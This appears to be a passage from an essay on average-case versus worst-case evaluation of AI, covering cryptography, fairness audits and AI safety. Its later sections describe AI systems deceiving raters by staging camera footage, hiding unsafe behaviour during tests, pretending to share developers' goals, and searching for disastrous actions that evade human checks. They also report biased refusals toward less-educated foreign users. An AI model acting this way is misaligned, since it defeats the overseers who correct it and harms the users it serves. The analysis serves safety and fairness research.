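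Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Each family also grew from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% doesn't estimate reliability in everyday use. It does show that models can fail at things they are able to do, because the best five could solve every family when given four attempts.

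*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of agents, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated airline customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on customer service and barely on the assistant tasks.

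Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a user phrased the same request differently. Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates more closely, but on the assistant tasks it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

The customer service results come from 26 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in 24 of the original 50. So the sampling problem affects measures of reliability too, and an average can mislead because the answer key is wrong.

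### Harms that no single output contains

Another objection is that some harms appear only when several outputs are considered together. Suppose a benefits office receives identical borderline claims from Ana and Ben. Approving both claims or refusing both would be defensible, but approving only one would be unfair.

A score that rates each decision separately and adds up the results can't capture this unfairness. The two fair outcomes, approving both Ana and Ben or refusing both, together contain one approval and one refusal for each person. The two unfair outcomes do too, so both pairs have the same total score, and no choice of points can put both fair outcomes above both unfair ones. Searching for the worst single decision wouldn't help either, since each decision is acceptable by itself. A model could approve 70% of men's borderline claims and 40% of women's without making one decision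 that a reviewer would call wrong.

### Measuring more and pricing mistakes

An engineer can accept both objections and still defend averages. The remedy for unreliable agents is to measure more. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run the same task repeatedly, vary its wording and surroundings, and test again as conditions change. They also recommend that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before putting an agent into regular use, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be a useful assistant if a person checks its work.

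Most of these new measures are also averages. Kelly and colleagues' 86% is an average over families of questions rather than single answers. The office can handle Ana and Ben's situation the same way, by treating a month of decisions as one case, giving it a loss that rises when similar claims get different treatment, and averaging over months. But grouping decisions leaves fewer cases, which widens the margin of error. If 10,000 decisions are grouped into batches of 200, the engineer has only 50 cases.

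The other remedy is to weight each error in the loss by its severity. Suppose missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as sending a healthy patient for an unnecessary biopsy. A model that makes 300 errors, 60 of them missed melanomas, has a total loss of 3,240. A model that makes 500 errors but misses only 20 melanomas has a total loss of 1,480, so an engineer minimizing average loss would choose the second model despite its higher error rate.

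Much then depends on how heavily each violation is weighted. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, and subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity one on 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging could hide rare catastrophes.

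An engineer could give the worst failures more weight in the average, but that brings the sampling problem back. Suppose an ordinary error counts as a loss of 1 and happens in 3% of cases, while a severe failure counts as a loss of a million and happens once in 100,000 cases. Ordinary errors then add 0.03 to the expected loss per case, and severe failures add 10. A test of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no severe failure, in which case the measured loss is about 0.03. If the test contains one, the measured loss is about 100. Both figures are far from the true value of about 10. A large enough test would give an accurate estimate, but only for failures that can occur in it, and the pattern that fools the mole model does not occur in ordinary photographs.

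## The case for assuming an adversary

The pattern that fools the mole model would never turn up by chance, but a life insurance applicant who wants to hide a melanoma could add that pattern to every photograph. An insurer can't use the 3% error rate to predict how the model will handle that applicant. Mathematicians and cryptographers had methods for reasoning about hardest cases and deliberate opponents long before anyone built advanced AI.

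### Counterexamples and hardest instances

A mathematical claim about all numbers is false if it fails for one of them. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number *N* above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to *N* have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). This holds for every *N* up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one. On a benchmark of random values of *N* below a billion, the conjecture would be correct over 99.9% of the time. Mathematicians still consider it false, partly because a proof that relied on it might apply it to the numbers where it fails.

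Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, are similarly strict when they rate a problem by its hardest instances. Pira and Rebentrost describe an extreme case in online learning, where a model learns from examples one at a time. In their case, an adversary may choose even the first example to mislead the model as much as possible.

### What a cryptographer proves

Cryptographers have a further reason to distrust experience. Users can't tell whether their cipher is unbroken or an enemy has broken it and is secretly reading their messages. Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (2002), argues that a security system without a proof is in a sense worthless, because the only thing a security system offers is the guarantee that nobody can crack it.

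The proof needs a threat model. In a typical one, the attacker knows the full design of the system and sees everything sent over the network, but doesn't have the secret key. The model also limits the attacker's computing power, because Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that a cipher can resist unlimited computation only if its key holds as much information as the messages it protects. Short keys are enough when computation is limited. A machine that checked a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try all 2<sup>128</sup> keys of a common modern cipher.

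If 𝒜 is the set of attackers that the threat model allows and *K* is a key, security means roughly that

$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ \Pr_{K}\big[A\text{ breaks the system with key }K\big]\le\varepsilon$$

for some tiny ε. The maximum covers every method of attack within the limits, including those that nobody has thought of yet. The probability is an average over random keys. Cryptographers can't demand security for each key separately, because for any particular key there is a short program that simply prints it. The attacker has to settle on a method before the user draws a key. Cryptographic security is therefore a worst case over attackers and an average case over keys.

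For most systems, nobody knows how to prove such a bound outright. Cryptographers instead prove that any method of breaking the system could be used to solve a mathematical problem that has gone unsolved for decades, such as factoring large numbers quickly. Goldwasser points out that either outcome is useful to someone, since users get a secure system or mathematicians get a fast way to factor.

### Why cryptography needs average-case hardness

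Since keys are random, the underlying problem has to be hard for random instances. *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) uses factoring as an example. Half of all whole numbers are even, and about 73% are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is easy to find a factor of most numbers. Cryptographers avoid these easy cases by multiplying two large random primes. They have no proof that these products are hard to factor on average. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (Li, Ng and Purcell, 2022) explains that cryptographers believe they are hard to factor because the best known algorithms are slow.

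P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. It concerns only worst cases. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, it is a long-standing open question whether P ≠ NP would be enough to give cryptographers the functions they need, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Hard instances might exist but be so rare, or so difficult to find, that nobody could make keys from them.

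For some problems, researchers can prove that the average instance is about as hard as the worst. Suppose a program can decrypt 1% of random messages sent under one public key of RSA, a widely used encryption system. An attacker who wants to read a message outside that 1% can encrypt a random number and multiply the result by the encrypted message, which gives the encryption of the message times the random number. This looks like any other random message, so the program has a 1% chance of decrypting it. If it succeeds, the attacker divides by the random number to get the original message. If it fails, the attacker tries again with a new random number, and on average this takes about a hundred attempts. *Quantum Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for All Linear Problems* (2022) notes that RSA has this kind of worst-case to average-case reduction only for fixed parameters. The argument compares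 messages under one key, so a different key could still be weaker.

Lattice cryptography offers a broader guarantee. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find the grid point nearest to the origin, apart from the origin itself. In a scheme by Oded Regev that Li and colleagues describe, the private key is a list of secret numbers *s*. The public key is a random table of numbers *A* together with

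$$b = As + e \pmod q$$

where *e* is a list of small random errors and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*. Each row is an equation in the secret numbers whose answer is slightly wrong. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* with school algebra. With them, each step of the algebra combines several errors, until they swamp the answer.

Regev proved that an efficient method for finding *s* in random instances would yield an efficient quantum method for finding nearly shortest vectors in every lattice. An attacker who could break typical keys could therefore, with a quantum computer, also find such vectors in the hardest lattices. Chen, Liu and Zhandry recount that Miklós Ajtai had earlier proved a similar result for a related problem.

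This still leaves open whether the hardest lattices are hard. Li and colleagues state as a conjecture that no fast algorithm exists for the approximate problems cryptographers use. Many deployed systems also use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the systems faster, but the proofs for those systems cover only lattices with the same structure.

### Two hardness assumptions in 2026

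In late 2026, AI models put unusual pressure on assumptions of this kind, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It states that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps on its hardest inputs. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

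OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. Both companies had their proofs checked by computer. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a smaller factor, it is

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

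For every positive *c*, the exponent falls below *cn* once *n* is large enough. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large set of people in a network who all know one another. Without the hypothesis, those arguments fail, though Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true.

No practical program became faster as a result. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method for solving such problems in practice.

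On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, including a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, responded the same day with its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). A structured lattice consists of several blocks. For a fixed number of blocks of size *n*, the attack's running time grows as *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible.

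ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers, use lattices of this type. But they keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, so the attack's advantage at large *n* doesn't carry over directly. The constants that the formula leaves out also greatly increase the number of steps. If the exponent were exactly log<sub>2</sub> *n*, an *n* of 256 would give 256<sup>8</sup>, or 2<sup>64</sup>, steps, which is within reach of a large computing operation. The panel estimates that attacking the smallest standard keys would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, which is far more than older attacks need.

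The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but can't yet say whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organizations that already use the standards to change nothing for now, because a hurried replacement is more likely to expose their data through a mistake. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical foundation of those systems. The panel considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure.

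The two episodes were somewhat connected. CIRG also mentions new attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation and run on ordinary computers, though they are only slightly faster than exponential time.

The practical margins held in both cases, but worst-case claims about widely used systems can also fail. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so years of apparently normal use had not revealed them.

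A proof that rests on an assumption is only as convincing as the search for flaws in that assumption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny, since a lack of known attacks may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) The panel asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

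### Security mindset

Most software has no mathematical proof of security, so security engineers rely on asking how someone could make a system fail. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, calls this habit the security mindset. In a 2008 essay he recalled an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company mailed a tube of ants to it. His friend was surprised that anyone sent ants by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

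Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, brought the security mindset into AI safety with two dialogues in 2017. He distinguished it from "ordinary paranoia", which means adding defences against each attack that comes to mind. An ordinarily paranoid engineer keeps adding protection around a file of users' passwords, while an engineer with the security mindset stores only scrambled versions that are very hard to reverse, so the passwords can stay secret even if someone steals the file. The second design depends on fewer assumptions. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI also needs the security mindset, because defences against imagined failures won't cover the ones nobody imagined.

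Shlegeris gives several reasons for worst-case thinking even if most AI systems, unlike spam filters, have no human adversaries. One is that the AI system itself may be looking for gaps.

### Christiano's search for failure stories

In 2021, Paul Christiano described a research method he had built from this habit. He wants to prevent an AI system from deliberately deceiving its developers and resisting correction. Most proposals for preventing this depend on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows, such as what kinds of concepts they learn. Christiano looks for training methods that would work whatever those facts are. He proposes a method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a deceptive system or needs too many resources to compete with less careful methods. If he can, he changes or abandons the method.

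For example, developers might train an AI system to predict what cameras will record if it follows a plan, and have people rate the predicted videos. The system then picks plans that people would rate highly. In Christiano's failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras in a way no rater can see, and shows a staged scene that looks better than anything real.

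Developers could respond by giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they missed. But the system's information about events off camera may come from a training process too complex to split into pieces that assistants could check. Developers could then require the system to use only models of the world that people can understand. But Christiano imagined a system that would predict the videos correctly by simulating the world atom by atom, without showing anybody what was going on.

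He then found a flaw in his story, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. A less extreme version of the story avoided this flaw, so he went back to improving the training method.

The main advantage of working this way is speed. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use simple, extreme cases, because the method is supposed to handle those too. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that theory would yield no big insights and only experiments would matter.

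Christiano's "worst case" is less exact than a complexity theorist's. A theorist can write down the precise network on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world, so researchers have to judge which stories are plausible. At best, he expects convincing arguments for safety and years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, rather than a proof. Cryptographers have similar evidence that factoring is hard.

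### Showing that a system cannot do something

In July 2026 Navaie drew two contrasts between mainstream AI research and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. The first is that a mainstream researcher may need only a handful of successes to show that a system has an ability, while an alignment researcher has to show that a hazardous behaviour is absent, even when users or unfamiliar conditions push the system towards it. If a system passes 99.9% of its tests, the alignment researcher learns more from the 0.1% that it failed.

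Navaie also contrasts raising average performance with limiting the probability and size of the worst outcomes. He treats the two contrasts as independent. A team could look for hazards and still report only the average success rate of its attacks, which leaves out how bad the worst successful attack was.

He adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so an apparent pass may be evidence of deception. A pass is evidence of deception only if a deceptive model is more likely to pass than a safe one. More often, a pass will be weak evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, that safe models always pass, and that deceptive models pass 90% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of deception only to about 9%. If deceptive models passed just 20% of the time, a pass would lower it to about 2%.

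Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system. He instead proposes eight research principles, one of which requires at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim. He compares the principles to the rules for clinical trials, which make claims about treatments easier to check even though no trial can cover every patient.

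### Whether alignment researchers do this

Navaie's evidence suggests that many alignment papers don't meet this standard. In a pilot study, he coded ten papers by himself and found worst-case or adversarial results in four (40%, 95% confidence interval 16.8% to 68.7%). None cited an independent check of its central claim. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks.

The 40% figure depends heavily on how Navaie chose the papers. The four that reported a worst case were all about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or robustness, where adversarial testing is the subject, while the other six were about training from human feedback or the internal workings of models. A sample with more red-teaming papers would probably have given a higher figure. Some of the six may have had no reason to report a worst case, since a study of how a network stores facts need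 not claim that any system is safe. Navaie has registered a larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second person coding them independently.

The pilot is too small to measure how common worst-case testing is, but its results are consistent with the idea that the practice is limited to particular specialties. If so, Navaie's contrasts more accurately describe what alignment research should do than what most of it does.

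### Unrealistic attackers

Worst-case work can also waste effort on an unrealistic attacker. Gilmer and colleagues made this complaint in 2018 about research on tiny changes to images. Christiano answers a similar complaint about his failure stories by arguing that simple cases are useful even if real neural networks are messier. He doubts that a technique that fails on simple kinds of reasoning would succeed on complicated ones. He also drops a story once it contradicts something he knows about the world.

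A stronger example comes from cryptography, where researchers designed lattice systems to resist large quantum computers long before anyone could build one. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when such computers exist, so designers who had waited for a realistic attacker would have started too late. For the same reason, Ryan considers it more urgent to replace the systems that protect secrets than those that produce digital signatures.

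But that reply works only if the imagined attacker is at least as capable as the real one. A system that resists both quantum and ordinary computers also resists an attacker with only a laptop. The attacker imagined in the image research was weaker than a real one in one respect, because a real attacker could knock the stop sign over.

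## The case for looking first at the worst-served group

The mole model fails dark-skinned patients six times as often as light-skinned ones, even when no one is attacking it. Fairness researchers would start with that gap, because a small group counts for little in an average. If the error rate for dark-skinned patients rose from 12% to 22%, the average would rise only from 3% to 4%, and an engineer could offset that by lowering the error rate for light-skinned patients by just over one point.

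The same error can also harm some people more than others. If a model classifies a melanoma as harmless, a patient with a good family doctor may get a second opinion, but one who can't afford another appointment, or doesn't know that a computer made the assessment, probably won't. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asks whether fairness should mean giving everyone an equal chance of a benefit or minimizing harm to the least advantaged. The group with the highest error rate may not be the least advantaged, but the case for looking at it first is strongest when it is.

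### A hospital algorithm that confused cost with illness

The founding medical example concerns the commercial algorithms that American health systems use to pick patients for programmes offering extra nursing and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

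The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

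To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This correction is idealized because it relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% if the algorithm predicted total costs, and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions.

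Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

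### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's results separately for each group, would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the hospital algorithm if the evaluators had compared predicted costs with actual costs. At the median risk score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health, so evaluators need to choose the right outcome as well as the right groups.

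Finding the worst-served group also requires choosing which rate to compare. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give an example with two groups of four people, two of them qualified in each group. A system accepts the two qualified people in one group and the two unqualified people in the other. Both groups have the same acceptance rate, but all the errors are in the second group.

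Their figures for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, show how much this choice matters. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. The first kind of error can keep a person in jail, while the second usually benefits the defendant. An evaluator concerned with harm to defendants would therefore conclude that COMPAS served Black defendants worse.

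### Equal by race, equal by sex

An evaluation can use the right outcome and the right rate and still miss a failure if its groups are too broad. The failure may appear only in an intersectional group, which combines two or more attributes, such as race and sex. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* describes a system that accepts every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, the system accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

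The failure can also be concentrated in one small group, as in these invented error rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2% (6 of 300) | 14% (14 of 100) | 5% (20 of 400) |
| White | 6% (54 of 900) | 4% (36 of 900) | 5% (90 of 1,800) |
| Both races | 5% (60 of 1,200) | 5% (50 of 1,000) | 5% (110 of 2,200) |

An evaluator who compared error rates by race, and then by sex, would find 5% for each race and each sex. But Black women suffer nine more errors than they would at a 5% rate. White men also suffer nine more, but there are 900 of them, so their rate is only one point higher.

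Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that common techniques for making models fairer often equalize results for single attributes but leave large gaps between combinations of attributes.

Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because 18 yes-or-no attributes already produce 262,144 of them. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst violation is computationally hard in the worst case, but also that it is equivalent to a standard learning problem, which ordinary software often solves well on real data. Their training method is a game in which an "auditor" looks for the group with the largest violation and a "learner" adjusts the model in response.

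### Multicalibration

A model that predicts probabilities is *calibrated* if its predictions match how often things happen. Of the people it gives an 80% chance of repaying a loan, about 80% should repay. A model can be calibrated for a broad group and still be unfair to some of its members. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a lender that makes little effort to study a disadvantaged community and gives every member the community's average chance of repaying. The predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender turns down members who would certainly repay.

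*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group in a large collection 𝒞, whose members can overlap. If *f*(*X*) is the prediction for a person *X*, and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the requirement is roughly that

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y-f(X)\ \big|\ X\in S,\ f(X)=v\,\big]\Big|\le\alpha$$

for every group *S* in 𝒞 and every predicted value *v*, where α is a small tolerance. If 𝒞 includes the creditworthy members of the disadvantaged community, the lender can no longer give them the community average.

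To train such a model, a program searches for people in the same group, with the same predicted value, whose predictions are too high or too low on average. It shifts those predictions by the average error and searches again. Each correction also makes the model more accurate overall, lowering its mean squared error by *p*δ² when the predictions for a share *p* of the population are off by δ on average. If the predictions for 2% of people are 10 percentage points too low on average, the reduction is 0.02 × 0.1², or 0.0002. Squared error can't fall below zero, so if the groups have a minimum size, the program eventually has no corrections left to make.

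Protecting small groups therefore doesn't have to conflict with a good average. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that Meta uses in hundreds of its models. On one of the company's internal platforms, it reduced the average loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models.

But multicalibration can't fix a badly chosen target. The hospital's algorithm was already well calibrated by race for costs, and calibrating its cost predictions for thousands of smaller groups would not have turned them into predictions of illness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues name unfair data as the most important problem their method leaves unsolved.

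### Evidence from language models

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers added a short biography of the user to each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell most when the user was both less educated and not a native English speaker. Claude refused to answer foreign users in this group almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. These users may also find it hardest to notice a wrong answer. But the researchers acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures, and that people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

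More recent studies also find differences between groups, though the pattern depends on the model and the task. A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, summarizes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social background but none of the medical facts. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, estimated that women needed less pain medication.

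Some differences in treatment appear only for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared AI ratings of résumés with names suggesting a particular race and sex against ratings of résumés with no name. In one setting, a model gave lower ratings only when the name suggested a Black man. The authors treat this result as exploratory because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

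*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports bias scores for several models, and those for Gemini 3 Flash somewhat resemble the table above: −4.2 points for Black men, +13.4 for Black women, +9.4 for white men and −3.4 for white women. The simple averages are 4.6 for Black people and 3.0 for white people, and 2.6 for men and 5.0 for women, so an evaluator who looked only at the averages would see fairly small gaps. Some of the pattern could be noise, because each combination of race and gender covers only a fraction of the test cases.

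### Whether reasoning reduces bias

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and earlier studies disagree about whether this makes them fairer. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three 32-billion-parameter models, far smaller than the leading systems. They took up to 5,000 records from each of three datasets, on income, reoffending and credit card default. They described each person twice, changing only the sex or the race, and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person would default. Each model answered once with reasoning and once without. They counted a "flip" whenever the two descriptions got different answers.

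Across 41,404 usable pairs, reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508. The share of pairs with a flip rose from 1.7% to 8.6%, with increases for every model on every dataset. But the average gap between groups grew in only four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and stayed the same in one. The new flips largely cancelled out, because only the male or white version got a "yes" in 1,638 of them and only the female or non-white version did in 1,870. Comparing group averages would therefore miss most of these flips, just as it would miss the unfairness to Ana and Ben.

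The ratio of created to removed flips makes reasoning look worse than it is. Without reasoning, over 98% of pairs agreed, so reasoning could create far more flips than it could remove. It removed 90% of the existing flips and created flips in 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed. Pan and colleagues calculate that new flips would outnumber removed ones even if the answers to the two descriptions changed independently.

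The low flip rate without reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of fairness either. On the reoffending data, one model answered "no" to both descriptions in 4,981 of 5,000 pairs, and a model that gives everyone the same answer can't flip. A useful comparison would be how often changing an irrelevant detail, such as a middle initial, flips an answer. If that happens about as often as when race or sex is changed, the models are unreliable in general, and race and sex have little to do with the flips.

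### Who chooses the groups

Critics object that the choice of groups can be arbitrary or political. No method can protect every conceivable group, because any imperfect model fails the group of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues respond by protecting every group that a reasonably simple rule can define. Tax and colleagues ask engineers to list features, such as age and country, and then use software to find the combinations where predictions go wrong.

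Both approaches leave fewer choices to make, but somebody still picks the features, and neither can protect a group that the data don't identify. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that, in practice, multicalibration covers only groups that the developers specified or that the search happened to flag. In its experiments, one leading method used at most three attributes, which produced between 14 and 28 groups.

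Fairness researchers can reply that weighting groups by their size is also a choice. If evaluators publish their list of groups, people whose group is missing can at least complain.

### Small groups and noisy estimates

Small samples make group error rates uncertain, as with the mole model. In the table above, the 14% error rate for Black women has a margin of about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 21%. That is still enough to suggest a problem. With only 20 Black women in the test, the margin would be about 15 points, and the result would mean very little.

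Evaluators can improve the estimate without testing more people overall. If they tested 550 people from each of the four combinations, instead of 2,200 people in their natural proportions, the margin of error for Black women would fall to about 3 points. They could still calculate the overall average if they weighted each combination by its real share of users. This works only if they can find enough people from the smallest groups, which gets harder as the groups get narrower.

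Some measures reduce the noise by giving small groups less weight, but like averages, they can then hide large errors in those groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that a standard measure of multicalibration multiplies each group's error by the group's size. A group that makes up 1% of the population and gets predictions 30 percentage points too low then scores 0.003, the same as a whole population with predictions 0.3 percentage points too low. The paper therefore also reports the worst group's error without that weighting. Tax and colleagues separate the size of an error from the strength of the evidence for it, so a large but uncertain error can prompt more testing before anyone changes the model.

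### Harms that error rates miss

Some AI ethics researchers object more fundamentally that a system can be accurate for everyone and still do harm. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 essay in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue that more accurate predictive policing would leave many ethical problems with the legal system unsolved and could hide them. Suppose that police use a system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people in every neighbourhood. If they run 20,000 checks in one neighbourhood and 1,000 in another of the same size, they will wrongly flag about 200 people in the first and 10 in the second. Residents of the first neighbourhood face 20 times as many wrongful flags despite the equal error rates, in addition to the burden of living under constant surveillance.

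Evaluators can capture part of this by counting wrongful stops per resident instead of per check. Exclusion is harder to measure, because people a system never assesses have no error rate. Obermeyer and colleagues studied only insured patients, so their study could not show how the health system treated uninsured people.

Kusner and Loftus accept that some problems should not have an algorithmic solution. They see a warning sign when ethnic origin influences nearly all the information an algorithm would use. In such cases, they argue, the algorithm would only cover up a system that needs fundamental change. A disaggregated evaluation can help people recognize these cases, but only if they are willing to consider not using the algorithm.

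## Two reasons to expect the worst: optimization pressure and structural disadvantage

Safety researchers and fairness researchers both expect AI systems to do more damage than their average scores suggest. Safety researchers worry most about *optimization pressure*, a search by an attacker, a training process or an AI agent that tends to find and exploit failures. Fairness researchers more often point to *structural disadvantage*, the worse position that institutions and history have left a group in. New errors can deepen this disadvantage, and it can make a system fail people even when no person or machine is searching for failures.

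### Six reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons why an AI safety researcher might assume that something will go as badly as it could. The first is that something may be optimizing against the researcher. Suppose that people check every action an AI system proposes, and that 0.1% of its possible actions are disastrous but look harmless. A system that picked an action at random would have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. A hostile system that could consider 10,000 random actions before choosing would have a more than 99.99% chance of finding a disastrous one. If such actions were ten times rarer, it would still have a 63% chance.

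The second reason is that most of the available options may be bad. Training searches for a *policy*, the rule by which a model turns inputs into actions, and many policies may do equally well on the training tasks. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals in more ways than it can produce one that reliably shares them. Their argument doesn't require training to favor deceptive models. If training favored no policy over another, the chance of getting a safe one would equal the share of policies that are safe, so raising that share from 50% to 90% would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. An optimizer selecting for unsafe policies would still find one at either share.

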